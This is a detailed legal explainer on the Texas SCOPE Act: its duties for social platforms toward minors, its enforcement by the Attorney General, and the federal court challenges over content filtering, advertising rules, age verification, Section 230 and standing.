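# The Texas SCOPE Act: the Attorney General's enforcement and the court challenges

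## What the SCOPE Act requires and how it is enforced

The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act is a Texas law on how social media and similar online services treat users under 18. The Texas Legislature passed it in 2023 as House Bill 18, and most of it took effect on 1 September 2024. The Act limits what a service may do with a minor's data, requires the service to filter out several kinds of harmful content, and gives parents ways to supervise an account. The Texas Attorney General is its main enforcer. A federal district court has blocked parts of the Act, and the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, agreed to rehear the state's appeals in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026). The Attorney General has sued TikTok under other provisions of the Act.

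### Sponsors and passage

Representative Shelby Slawson, a Republican from Stephenville, wrote the bill. Bryan Hughes, a Republican from Mineola, sponsored it in the Senate, Texas Scorecard reported. In their statement of intent, published in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023), they warned of an "epidemic" of minors harming and killing themselves, abusing drugs and alcohol, and falling victim to traffickers and sexual predators, and they tied these harms to unrestricted use of social media. They also objected to the platforms' business model, saying that platforms collect vast amounts of data from minors and use it for addictive algorithms and manipulative advertising. They referred to "mounting evidence" but named no study. Slawson made the same case in a statement quoted by The Texas Tribune (2023), blaming "overexposure to digital platforms and predatory algorithms".

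The bill had broad support. According to LegiScan's *TX HB18* (2023), the House passed it by 125 votes to 20 on 26 April 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version by 31 to 0 on 23 May. The House at first refused the Senate's changes, then accepted them on 28 May by 120 to 21. The governor signed the bill on 13 June. A separate part of the bill, on electronic devices and software in public schools, took effect that day, according to the Texas Legislative Council's *Summary of Enactments 88th Texas Legislature* (2024).

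The Senate changed the bill substantially. The House version would have barred all online services, not just social platforms, from making any agreement with a known minor, including opening an account, without a parent's verifiable consent. It would also have required "reasonable care" to prevent self-harm, bullying, addictive patterns of use and other harms. The final Act dropped the consent requirement, so teenagers could still open accounts on their own. It also narrowed most of the duties to social platforms and replaced the duty of care with a duty to filter listed kinds of content. This became the Act's central duty, and because it depended on the subject matter of what people post, it exposed the Act to challenge under the First Amendment.

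Community Impact's *Texas House passes bill to shield teens from harmful content* (2023) reported Slawson's assurance that the House bill would not keep minors from information about gender and sexuality or from resources on sexual assault. The final Act does not expressly protect such material.

### Which services the Act covers

The Act is chapter 509 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code. Its duties apply to a "digital service provider", meaning a person or company that owns or operates an online service and decides both why and how the service collects and processes users' personal identifying information. Most of the duties apply only if the service allows users to interact socially with each other, create a public or semi-public profile, and post content that other users can see, for example on a message board, in a chat room or in a main feed (§ 509.002). A large video-sharing app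 would normally meet all three conditions, while a weather app would not.

The Act exempts state and local government, colleges and universities, small businesses as the US Small Business Administration defines them, financial institutions and health-care bodies under federal privacy rules, and companies that mainly provide education services to schools and students. It also exempts services that offer only e-mail or direct messaging. Internet service providers, search engines and cloud companies are exempt when they only provide access to other people's content, unless they are responsible for creating the harmful content.

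One exemption that is harder to apply covers a service that primarily gives users access to news, sports, commerce or content "primarily generated or selected" by the provider, so long as any chat or comment function is incidental. Newspaper sites with comment sections and film-streaming catalogues fit easily. But the Act does not define "selected" or address services whose own software writes much of what users read, such as chatbots. The provider of such a service could argue that it generates the content, but it would still have to show that its social features are incidental.

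### The duties, followed through one account

When a 16-year-old in Texas signs up for a video-sharing app that the Act covers, the company may not open an account for her until she registers her age (§ 509.051). She only has to state her age; the company need not inspect an identity document or scan her face. If she answers truthfully, she counts as a known minor until after her 18th birthday, and she can change the registered age only through a commercially reasonable review process.

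If a minor registers as a 19-year-old, most of the protections do not take effect. Her parents can still trigger them by telling the company her real age, successfully disputing the age she registered, or using another parental power under the Act. The law then treats the company as having actual knowledge that she is a minor. It is less clear whether a company can "know" a user's age in some other way, such as from its own data. The general definition covers anyone a provider "knows to be a minor", and the Act does not expressly limit that knowledge to registration and parental notice.

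Once a company knows that a user is a minor, default limits apply to the minor's data and spending (§ 509.052). The company may collect only the personal information reasonably necessary to provide the service, and may use that information only for the purpose for which it was collected. It may not share, disclose or sell the information, collect the minor's precise location, let the minor make purchases, or show the minor targeted advertising. A verified parent can change any of these defaults. The Act allows some uses of data whatever the parent decides, including those necessary to answer an official investigation, block spam, prevent crime or keep harmful material from minors (§ 509.059).

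The filtering duty concerns what she sees (§ 509.053). The company must develop and carry out a strategy to prevent her exposure to "harmful material", a term that Texas criminal law reserves for sexual material that appeals to a minor's prurient interest, is patently offensive by adult standards of what suits minors, and has no redeeming social value for them. The duty extends well beyond sexual material. It also reaches content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" any of the following:

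- suicide, self-harm or eating disorders
- substance abuse
- stalking, bullying or harassment
- grooming, trafficking, child pornography and other sexual exploitation or abuse

The Act requires the company to keep a comprehensive list of content to block and to enforce it with filtering technology. The company must use hash-sharing, in which companies exchange digital fingerprints of known files so that each can recognise copies. It must also maintain a database of the misspellings, hashtags and look-alike characters that people use to evade filters, and have human reviewers check that the filters work. It must make a description of the categories it filters available to users, and its algorithm code available to independent security researchers, although § 509.058, which protects trade secrets, may greatly weaken the code requirement. Outside reviews, audits and industry partnerships are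 optional.

The Act does not define "promotes" or "glorifies", and it can be hard to decide what the listed verbs cover. A video that urges viewers to starve themselves plainly promotes an eating disorder, but a recovering patient's frank account of the same illness is harder to judge. The company has to make this decision for every such video that might appear in the girl's feed.

The company must make a commercially reasonable effort to ensure that the algorithm that ranks and recommends videos to her does not interfere with its filtering duty (§ 509.056(1)). It must also publish an overview of how its algorithms promote, rank or filter content and what personal information they use (§ 509.056(2)).

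Two rules cover advertising. The targeted-advertising rule (§ 509.052(2)(D)) forbids a company to show a minor any targeted advertisement, even one for running shoes or a college fair, unless a verified parent agrees. The chapter does not define "targeted advertising." The unlawful-advertising rule (§ 509.055) requires a company to make a commercially reasonable effort to stop advertisers from targeting a minor with a product, service or activity that is unlawful for minors in Texas, such as alcohol or tobacco. Parents cannot waive this second rule.

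If her mother wants to supervise the account, the company must first verify the mother's identity and her relationship to the girl by a commercially reasonable method (§ 509.101). The Act does not require particular documents. The company must then give the mother tools to control privacy and account settings, to change the default limits on data, purchases and targeted advertising, and to monitor and cap the time her daughter spends on the app (§ 509.054). She may also ask to review, download or delete the personal information the company holds about her daughter (§ 509.103). For a child in state care, the Department of Family and Protective Services may choose a caregiver or staff member to fill the parent's role.

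A verified parent may alter the duties in § 509.052, but the Act does not expressly allow parents to alter the filtering duty. A parent who thinks their child would benefit from a blocked video about addiction cannot require the company to show it.

The age-verification rule (§ 509.057) applies to a provider that knowingly publishes or distributes material more than one-third of which is obscene or harmful to minors, even if its site has no social features. The provider must use a commercially reasonable method to verify that each person seeking access is at least 18. It must therefore turn away a 16-year-old and check the age of every adult, including those who want only the material that is not obscene or harmful to minors.

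### Enforcement

A violation of the SCOPE Act counts as a deceptive act or practice under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer-protection law. Only the consumer protection division of the Attorney General's office may sue over a violation (§ 509.151), although local prosecutors can sue under the DTPA in other matters.

Section 17.47 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* gives the division its powers. The division may ask a state court to order a company to stop violating the law, and it may seek a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. In setting the amount, the judge or jury must consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's record, the sum needed to deter future violations, the economic effect on the company and whether the company knew its conduct was illegal. The court may also order compensation for identifiable people who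 suffered actual damages.

Neither § 17.47 nor the SCOPE Act defines what counts as one violation, and for a large platform, how a court counts violations could matter more than the $10,000 maximum for each. If a court treated each minor's account as one violation, 1,000 accounts would expose a company to penalties of up to $10 million. Counting each unlawful advertisement separately could produce a far higher total.

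The division must normally contact the company at least seven days before suing and describe the alleged conduct in general terms. It can skip this step in an emergency, or if it has good cause to believe that the company would destroy records or evade service of the lawsuit. Fixing the problem during the notice period does not give the company a right to avoid suit, and the state may still seek an injunction after the conduct has stopped.

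Parents have a much narrower remedy. The parent or guardian of a known minor affected by a violation may ask a court to declare the parties' legal rights or to issue an injunction against the provider (§ 509.152). The Act gives parents no claim for damages, and courts may not certify their cases as class actions. The Texas Attorney General's online guide, *Securing Children Online Through Parental Empowerment ("SCOPE") Act*, mentions the declaration but omits the injunction and the one-third threshold in the age-verification rule.

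### Legal terms in the court challenges

Two groups of plaintiffs sued the Attorney General in federal court in the summer of 2024, shortly before the Act took effect. Both asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while a case is pending. Judge Douglas (2026) set out the usual four-part test, drawn from earlier cases, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, a panel opinion that the full court has since vacated. The plaintiff must show that it is substantially likely to win, that it faces a substantial threat of irreparable injury, that this injury outweighs the harm an injunction would cause, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Courts treat even a brief loss of free-speech rights as irreparable, so in a First Amendment case the likelihood of winning usually decides whether the injunction is granted. Because the court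 is only predicting who will win, the final judgment can go the other way.

That prediction depends heavily on how closely the court examines the law. Strict scrutiny generally applies when a law restricts speech because of its subject or viewpoint. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy and often applies to rules that hold regardless of the message, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers. Under this test, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

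A plaintiff must also decide how much of the law to challenge. An as-applied challenge contests the law's use against particular people or conduct, while a facial challenge contests a provision itself and can block it in all its applications. To win a facial challenge in a free-speech case, the plaintiff must show that a substantial number of the provision's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. This test is hard to meet in a challenge to the whole SCOPE Act, which limits the collection of location data and the sale of personal information in addition to setting rules on content.

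Section 230 can be used to challenge a state law without relying on the First Amendment. This federal statute, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, provides that an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of content supplied by others. If a user posts a defamatory video, the injured person can generally sue the user but not the platform. Federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, and Section 230 expressly rules out liability under inconsistent state laws. The dispute over the filtering duty is whether penalising a company for showing a minor someone else's post treats the company as that post's publisher. If a court finds that it does, the court can block the duty without deciding whether the duty also violates the First Amendment.

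## The technology companies' challenge to the content-filtering duty

Two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice, sued the Texas Attorney General on 30 July 2024, a month before most of the SCOPE Act took effect. On 30 August, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2024), Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas issued a preliminary injunction against the filtering duty, including the matching rule for algorithms. A Fifth Circuit panel upheld the injunction 2–1 on 24 July 2026, but the full Fifth Circuit vacated the panel's opinion on 28 October, so the panel's holdings are not current law. The October order did not lift the injunction. The panel's majority and dissent are still useful because they set out the Section 230 dispute that the full court will rehear.

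### The trade groups and their request

CCIA's members include Google (which owns YouTube), Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads) and X. NetChoice represents those companies and the owners of Snapchat, Pinterest and Nextdoor. The groups asked Pitman to block the entire Act. Their broadest argument was that the Act's definition of a covered service singles out social speech, which makes every duty that depends on the definition unconstitutional. They also argued that the Act was too vague, that the filtering duty was a prior restraint (a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it), and that Section 230 preempted the duty. They did not challenge the age-verification rule.

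Texas replied that the case did not belong in federal court, where states are generally immune from suit. Plaintiffs may sue an official who enforces an unlawful statute, but Texas said that Attorney General Ken Paxton merely had discretion to enforce the Act and had taken no step to do so. Pitman rejected this argument because the Act assigns enforcement to Paxton's consumer protection division, Paxton had not promised to leave the Act unenforced, and he had said in his court filing that social media was hurting children "at an alarming and growing rate". The groups also had standing, because the Act regulates their members directly. The students and others who brought the second lawsuit had more difficulty showing standing, since the Act imposes no duties on them.

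### Strict scrutiny

The filtering duty requires services to block specified categories of speech. Pitman called this "as content based as it gets" and applied strict scrutiny, so Texas had to justify both its aims and its methods.

Pitman accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in some of what the duty covers, such as keeping minors away from material that facilitates sexual abuse. But under the duty, a post supporting looser drug laws could also count as promoting substance abuse, and a moral defence of physician-assisted suicide could count as promoting suicide. He relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that a state's power to protect children does not include a general power to decide which ideas they may encounter.

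Texas also failed to justify its methods. It had not shown that giving parents more information and better supervision tools would be inadequate, or that measures such as hash-sharing were necessary. The groups had shown that many services already moderate content for minors. The Act does require supervision tools (§ 509.054), and Texas could argue that these protect only children whose parents use them, but under strict scrutiny Texas had to prove that.

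Pitman found the duty both too broad and too narrow. It was too broad because undefined terms would lead services to filter far more than the state needed. He questioned, for example, what it means for content to "promote" grooming. He considered the duty's gaps a more serious problem. A teenager could read the philosopher Peter Singer's case for physician-assisted suicide on Google Books, but might not be able to watch Singer's lectures on YouTube or discuss the same book on the review site Goodreads. Pitman did not explain which exemption would cover Google Books, but his wider point does not depend on that example. The Act exempts services that mainly provide news or their own content, even if they publish an article that glorifies an eating disorder.

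Pitman saw these defects in every use of the filtering duty, so he blocked it on its face. He acknowledged that the First Amendment generally does not protect child pornography, but he considered unprotected material only a small part of what the duty covers. The injunction therefore stops Texas from enforcing even the parts of the duty where the state's interest is clearest, although criminal laws against child pornography still apply.

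### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning, or if it is so indefinite that officials can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this test more strictly to laws that restrict speech.

Pitman criticised the verbs "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" and the topics attached to them. The Supreme Court had already found "promote" too vague in *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), a case about an oath requiring teachers to promote respect for the flag. Pitman thought "glorify" was worse, because it could describe any favourable depiction. He asked whether a beer advertisement glorifies substance abuse, and whether *Othello* glorifies suicide. NetChoice goes further on its web page about the case and lists Sherlock Holmes, *The Goonies* and the Declaration of Independence among the works that services might censor by accident. That list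 depends on an extremely broad reading of the Act, which no court has adopted.

The Act also does not say when drinking becomes substance abuse, when an extreme diet becomes an eating disorder, or what counts as grooming. Pitman worried that an attorney general could exploit these gaps, for example by treating posts that support gay and transgender people as grooming, or by pursuing posts about marijuana while ignoring posts about alcohol.

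Texas offered a narrower reading, in which the verbs cover only speech that helps bring about an unlawful act. Pitman answered that the Legislature could have written that limit but did not, and that the list includes lawful conduct, such as having an eating disorder. Texas also pointed out that the Act's terms came from the companies' own content policies, which is a fair point against the idea that the words have no workable meaning. But a company decides what its own rules mean. As Pitman noted, Facebook may know what it means by "glorify" without knowing whether Paxton or a Texas court would agree.

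The companies said that this uncertainty would make them remove too much content. According to Douglas, a YouTube executive said in a declaration that YouTube might need an "overinclusive approach" because it would risk liability whenever a minor saw content that even referred to self-harm. The executive had an interest in the outcome and spoke only of what YouTube "may" do. Still, companies have an incentive to block too much, because they risk a civil penalty for leaving up a doubtful post and the Act provides no penalty for blocking a harmless one.

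### Section 230 in the district court

Pitman's last ground was preemption by Section 230. Companies usually invoke Section 230 as a defence when someone sues over a post, and courts have been sceptical of using it to strike down legislation. In *Another Texas Online Censorship Law Partially Enjoined*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) noted with approval that Pitman had used it that way.

Two Fifth Circuit precedents on Section 230 reached different results. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), the plaintiffs accused the social network of failing to take basic safety measures after an adult used the site to communicate with a minor and later sexually assaulted her. The court held that Section 230 barred the claim because decisions about monitoring, screening and deleting content are a publisher's decisions. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024) concerned another Texas law, which requires pornographic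 websites to check their visitors' ages. The court held that Section 230 did not preempt that law because a site violates it by failing to check ages, whether or not anything on the site harms anyone. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2025 on First Amendment grounds.

Texas compared the filtering duty to the age-check law, arguing that both punish only a failure to follow the statute. Pitman tested this argument with a hypothetical law requiring social media sites to remove defamatory content. Section 230 would allow that law under Texas's theory, because a site would be liable for disobeying the statute, not for the defamation. But the law would in effect hold the site responsible for its users' defamatory posts, which Section 230 forbids.

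### Why Pitman left the rest of the Act in force

Pitman agreed with the groups that the definition of a covered service depends on content. He compared two services that let users interact in exactly the same way, one mainly providing news and the other mainly providing updates about friends and family. The Act exempts the first and regulates the second, though they differ only in content. He concluded that strict scrutiny applied to all the provisions that depend on the definition.

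Judge Pitman did not block all of the Act's provisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on content moderation, the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider everything a law regulates before blocking it on its face. The groups challenging the Act had concentrated on the filtering duty and had not done this analysis for the rest of the Act. Pitman thought that the limits on collecting personal data and location mainly regulate conduct, and he was not convinced that letting parents change a child's privacy settings raises a free-speech problem at all. He saw possible arguments against some of these provisions, for example that capping a child's time online reduces the speech she can hear, but the groups had not developed them.

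He also rejected the claim that the definition of a covered service was too vague. Terms such as "socially interact" have an ordinary meaning in context, and no one seriously doubted that the Act covers Facebook, Snapchat, X and YouTube. A smaller company that cannot tell whether the Act applies to it could bring its own case later.

Goldman criticised this approach for avoiding what he considered the Act's central defect. He argued that if a state cannot constitutionally make services sort minors from adults, none of the duties to minors can operate. But the groups' motion had not challenged age verification, and under the sign-up rule in § 509.051, users only have to state their age. It is therefore hard to fault Pitman for deciding the narrower case before him.

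The injunction bars Paxton and those working under him from enforcing §§ 509.053 and 509.056(1) against the two groups and their members. It does not protect companies outside the groups or mention parents, who have a separate right to sue. A nonmember sued by Paxton, or any company sued by a parent, could raise the same objections, but it would have to persuade a court itself.

### The Section 230 dispute on appeal

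Texas appealed on 5 September 2024, and a panel in New Orleans heard oral argument on 3 November 2025, according to CCIA (2025). Judge Dana Douglas, writing for herself and Judge Patrick Higginbotham, upheld the injunction on Section 230 grounds alone. Courts normally decide a case on statutory grounds before turning to the Constitution, so the panel did not review Pitman's conclusions on strict scrutiny and vagueness.

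Douglas took her test from *A.B. v. Salesforce* (2024). The plaintiff accused Salesforce of knowingly benefiting from sex trafficking by providing tools and support to a website that carried trafficking advertisements. The Fifth Circuit let the claim proceed. It explained that courts should look at what the legal duty requires, and that Section 230 bars the claim if the duty would necessarily make an internet company monitor, alter or remove other people's content. Douglas thought the filtering duty plainly fails this test. She quoted the court's distinction from the age-check case that "publishers do not filter audiences; they filter content."

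Texas repeated that the Act punishes companies for failing to follow a statute, not for harm caused by posts, and that a company could therefore break the law before any child was harmed. Douglas replied that this made the state's control over publishing broader. She also doubted that the Act was unconcerned with harm, since the title of § 509.053 refers to a duty "to Prevent Harm to Known Minors" and parents may sue only if a violation has affected their child. Like Pitman, she warned that Texas's theory would allow any state to take the tort claims that Section 230 bars and rewrite them as statutory duties.

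Texas's other argument relied on *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. Section 230 covers only information provided by "another", so Texas argued that the statute does not apply if the feed is the company's own speech. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, had accepted similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), when it allowed negligence and product-liability claims that TikTok's algorithm had promoted harmful videos.

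Judge James Ho adopted this argument in his dissent. He compared a platform to a library, which expresses itself by choosing its books but does not speak the words inside them. He wrote that the posts in a child's feed are other people's speech, while the algorithm that selects them is the company's. In his view, the Act regulates only the selection, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to keep harmful posts from children without making them liable merely because one gets through. Ho noted that *Salesforce* itself had cited *Anderson*, and he quoted Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that platforms claim their feeds as protected speech, then deny responsibility when someone sues.

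Douglas conceded that her holding might strengthen the impression that Section 230 serves as what Thomas called a "get-out-of-jail free card". But she saw no contradiction in a company having both First Amendment and Section 230 protection. A newspaper's choice of letters to print is both its own expression and an act of publishing what others wrote, and the same can be true of a feed. On this view, the First Amendment protects a company's editorial choices from unconstitutional regulation, while Section 230 protects them from civil liability based on others' content. She wrote that *Anderson* wrongly assumed a company could have only one of these protections, and that the Third Circuit had acknowledged its decision might conflict with Fifth Circuit precedent. She also rejected Texas's appeal to the presumption that federal law does not displace state laws protecting children, because Congress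 had made its intention clear in Section 230.

### A self-harm post in a 15-year-old's feed

Suppose a 15-year-old in Texas has registered her true age with a video app, and the app's algorithm shows her a stranger's post that presents self-harm as a good way to cope.

Texas's argument about statutory compliance is strongest if the company has skipped a required step, such as keeping the database of evasive misspellings. The state could then prove a violation without showing that the post had harmed the girl, or even that she had seen it. But the database matters only because it helps the company find and block such posts. The company cannot comply without examining what its users write, whereas it can check a visitor's age without looking at any posts. Under the *Salesforce* test, the majority's argument is stronger.

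Ho's argument is harder to dismiss. The stranger wrote the post, but the company's system recommended it to a 15-year-old, and the company could stop recommending it to minors without deleting it. Under the majority's approach, a company would get the same protection from the filtering duty whether it only stored the post or promoted fifty like it to the same girl.

The argument is weaker if she reaches the post through a link from a friend. The company has not recommended the post in that case, but the filtering duty still applies because it requires the company to prevent her exposure however she arrives. Ho would have to treat the failure to block a post as curation too, which would leave little for Section 230 to protect. Clay Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas*, likewise warned that the dissent would undermine the platforms' protection. The algorithm rule in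 § 509.056(1) fits Ho's theory better than the filtering duty because it concerns only how a service ranks and recommends content. But Ho did not defend the rule separately, and Douglas treated it as part of the same duty.

Ho's theory also creates a difficulty for Texas. If the choice to show the girl this post is the company's own speech, the state is regulating that speech based on its subject and must defend the filtering duty under the First Amendment. Texas has already lost that argument before Pitman. Ho stressed the state's interest in protecting children and would have asked the Texas Supreme Court to interpret the Act before deciding the question. That court could read "promotes" and "glorifies" narrowly enough to leave up a recovering teenager's account of her own self-harm. That reading would help Texas on vagueness and overbreadth, but it would not fill the gaps that Pitman found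 in the duty's coverage.

### The rehearing papers

On 28 August 2026, Texas asked the full court to rehear the case. It made the same distinction as Ho, arguing that the Act regulates the companies' "own speech and expressive products" and imposes no liability for what third parties say, according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026). CCIA and NetChoice filed their opposition on 24 September, urging the court to leave the panel's decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Court Should Reject Texas Push To Revive 'Harmful' Content Law* (2026).

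Texas had reason to expect sympathy from several judges. In December 2023 the full court declined to rehear *Doe v. Snap*, a suit by a young man whose teacher had abused him when he was 15 and sent him sexually explicit material on Snapchat. Judge Jennifer Elrod (2023), now the chief judge, dissented with six colleagues and called the circuit's interpretation of Section 230 "atextual", meaning without a basis in the statute's words. Ho did not take part in that vote. All seven dissenters still sit on the court, and with Ho they make up eight of the 17 judges named in the October rehearing order, one short of a majority. Their votes are not certain. *Doe v. Snap* was a suit for damages over one child's abuse, and a judge who would have let it proceed could still decide that a state law requiring companies to filter users' posts treats those companies as publishers.

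## The students' challenge and the rehearing by the full appeals court

The second lawsuit came from social media users. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas (SEAT), a coalition of students from middle school to college, sued the Attorney General on 16 August 2024, together with a teenager, an advertising agency and an adult who posts about mental health. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2025), Judge Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the filtering duty for a second time on 7 February 2025. He also blocked both advertising rules and the age-verification rule. The Fifth Circuit panel set his order aside in July 2026, mostly because it thought the plaintiffs lacked standing, but the full court has since vacated the panel's opinion.

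### The four plaintiffs

SEAT uses Instagram to campaign on state legislation. It feared that platforms would hide its posts supporting laws against bullying and against book bans, because the posts mention bullying, suicide and human trafficking.

M.F., a 16-year-old high school student, uses social media to find music and to research topics for his debate team. He expected to lose access to songs that refer to suicide, such as R.E.M.'s "Everybody Hurts", and to material on whether marijuana should be legal.

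The Ampersand Group, an advertising agency in Austin, runs public-service campaigns, including one that taught teenagers the warning signs of sex trafficking. After the Act took effect, the agency stopped seeking grants for youth campaigns. It passed up a grant to advertise for Sandy Hook Promise, a school-safety charity, partly because it feared that platforms would have to block the advertisements.

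Brandon Closson posts about living with bipolar disorder. One of his posts uses a video of a gorilla drinking beer to illustrate a last binge before getting sober, and warns viewers against drinking to cope with the illness, as he once did. He worried that a filter would not detect the joke or the warning, and would classify the post as glorifying substance abuse.

### The advertising rules

Texas defended the advertising rules as limits on commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a commercial transaction. The First Amendment protects such speech less. Pitman rejected the argument because the Act refers simply to "advertising", a word that covers a vaccination campaign as well as an advertisement for shoes. Texas asked him to read the word as "paid advertising", but he said he could not add a limit the Legislature had left out. He therefore applied strict scrutiny.

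Texas had described the general harms of social media, including overuse, posts that may encourage eating disorders, and adults who prey on children, but it had not explained why those harms justified keeping all targeted advertising from teenagers. Pitman pointed out that the same argument could justify restricting any part of social media. The targeted-advertising rule also did not distinguish between harmful and helpful advertisements. Texas called it "absurd" to restrict a university's notice about scholarships, but Pitman found no exception for such notices in the text.

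He also found gaps in the rule, since a teenager could still see targeted advertisements on an exempt sports or shopping site, or on a social platform if a parent agreed. In *Brown*, which concerned a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, the Supreme Court had asked how a product could be so dangerous if a minor could get it with one parent's approval.

That objection is weaker if the rule is meant to protect privacy. The rule appears in a list of limits on personal data, and privacy laws often let people consent to uses of data that would otherwise be unlawful. In the vacated panel opinion, Douglas suggested using another Texas statute's definition of "targeted advertising", which covers advertising based on personal data gathered from someone's activity over time and across other platforms. Under that definition, an agency could still place a health advertisement beside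 videos that teenagers like. Pitman did not consider this reading, which would resolve much of his concern about breadth. Texas would still have to explain why exempt sites may target the same teenagers.

Pitman discussed the unlawful-advertising rule together with the targeted-advertising rule, but most of his reasoning does not fit the former well, because it is narrower and has no exception for parental consent. His separate finding that the rule is vague is more convincing. The rule applies to advertisements that "facilitate, promote, or offer" something unlawful, and he had already found "facilitate" and "promote" too vague in the filtering duty. He did not find the word "advertising" too vague.

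On appeal, Texas argued that the rule mainly restricts speech the First Amendment does not protect, such as advertisements for illegal products. The students' lawyers replied in *Response Brief for Appellees Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, et al* (Sieff, Gossett and colleagues, 2025) that "promote" also covers political advocacy. Texas can easily defend applying the rule to a beer advertisement aimed at 15-year-olds, but an advertisement urging the Legislature to legalise marijuana is much harder, because it is political advocacy that a company could read as promoting an unlawful activity.

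### Age verification and age registration

Texas hardly defended the age-verification rule in the district court. It conceded that the rule "realistically shares the same fate" as the filtering duty, and Pitman agreed. He wrote that Texas had not identified the interest the rule served or shown that a narrower measure would fail. A site covered by the rule would have to turn minors away even if most of its material was suitable for them. It might also remove lawful adult material to stay below the one-third threshold.

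Part of Pitman's reasoning was doubtful from the start. He said the Act did not define "harmful", but § 509.001(3) uses the Texas Penal Code's definition of "harmful material".

The Supreme Court undermined the rest on 27 June 2025. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it upheld Texas's separate age-check law for pornographic websites, which has the same one-third threshold. The Court reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that adults can still see it after proving their age. It concluded that the law burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, which the law passed. Pitman had applied strict scrutiny to a very similar rule.

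The students filed their appeal brief six days later. They still believed that the age-verification rule restricted the rights of Texans of all ages, but they acknowledged that the Supreme Court had upheld a "materially similar" requirement in the pornography law and stopped defending that part of the injunction. They continued to defend the rest, arguing that the filtering duty and the advertising rules, unlike the pornography law, restrict political advocacy and discussion of lawful conduct.

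Pitman had refused to block the age-registration rule because the students had not shown that stating an age, by itself, stops anyone from speaking or reading. In his view, registration threatened speech only when combined with duties he was already blocking. He treated the parent-verification process the same way. Both requirements therefore remain in force.

### Whether users can sue over duties placed on platforms

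To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A company that risks penalties under the Act can usually show this. Closson faces no penalties, so the Act would injure him only if a platform hid his posts from minors to comply.

Pitman thought this was enough. He relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court let publishers challenge a Rhode Island campaign that pressured distributors to stop selling certain books. He also relied on *Book People v. Wong* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit let booksellers challenge a Texas law on the books that school districts could buy. The districts' decisions caused the booksellers' losses, but the state had coerced those decisions, and the districts would "react in predictable ways". Pitman expected platforms to respond to the threat of penalties just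 as predictably.

He also noticed that Texas had taken nearly the opposite position in the technology companies' case. It had argued that the companies could not sue over speech restrictions that affected their users, and that nothing prevented the users from suing for themselves.

Texas's best authority was *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The plaintiffs included social media users who said federal officials had pressured platforms to suppress their posts, some about COVID-19. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause future removals. Pitman reasoned that *Murthy* did not control because the SCOPE Act itself orders platforms to block speech.

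The students' lawyers, Sieff and colleagues, developed this argument on appeal by citing declarations from the technology companies' case to show that platforms allowed the plaintiffs' posts and would moderate more aggressively only because of the Act. Texas argued that the plaintiffs were safe because the filtering duty, properly read, did not cover their posts. The lawyers replied that a court deciding standing should assume the plaintiffs' interpretation of the law is correct, because otherwise it would be deciding the merits too early. They also argued that Texas could not remove the injury by promising to enforce the duty narrowly, since a later official could break that promise.

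Douglas concluded that the students had not shown a substantial risk that at least one platform would soon restrict at least one plaintiff's speech because of the Act. They had to show that platforms would interpret the filtering duty broadly and that the platforms' filters would then catch these particular posts. The record did not show that platforms would block every post containing a word such as "bullying". The YouTube executive's declaration was the most specific evidence, but she found it too tentative. Closson's posts were plainly meant to help people, and Douglas saw no clear evidence that platforms would treat them as promoting substance abuse or eating disorders.

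She also distinguished the book cases. In *Bantam Books*, distributors had already withdrawn some of the publishers' books. The law in *Book People* required the booksellers themselves to rate books for sexual content or lose their sales to schools. The students had not identified any case in which a court let plaintiffs challenge a law that did not directly apply to them, before it was enforced, because it chilled their speech. Douglas regarded Ampersand's decision to pass up the Sandy Hook grant as a self-inflicted loss because the agency had not shown that platforms were likely to block the advertisements.

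Ho agreed that the court should set the injunction aside, but he did not discuss standing, so only two judges endorsed this reasoning.

The evidence on the filtering duty was thin, and Douglas was entitled to ask for more than fear. But much of the uncertainty exists because the Act does not define verbs such as "glorifies". If users must first prove how platforms will interpret these verbs, they may have to wait until their posts are removed, and platforms do not always explain why they remove posts.

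The panel's reasoning is less convincing on the targeted-advertising rule, where M.F. did not have to predict how a platform would interpret a vague word. He wanted targeted advertisements, which the rule plainly restricts, and had found one for trousers useful. Although Douglas accepted that M.F. had identified a category of speech that the Act "unambiguously" covers, she held that he lacked standing because he had not named particular speakers or topics he would lose access to. But in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Supreme Court let consumers challenge a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. Those consumers also wanted a kind of information, and M.F.'s claim resembles theirs more than Douglas acknowledged.

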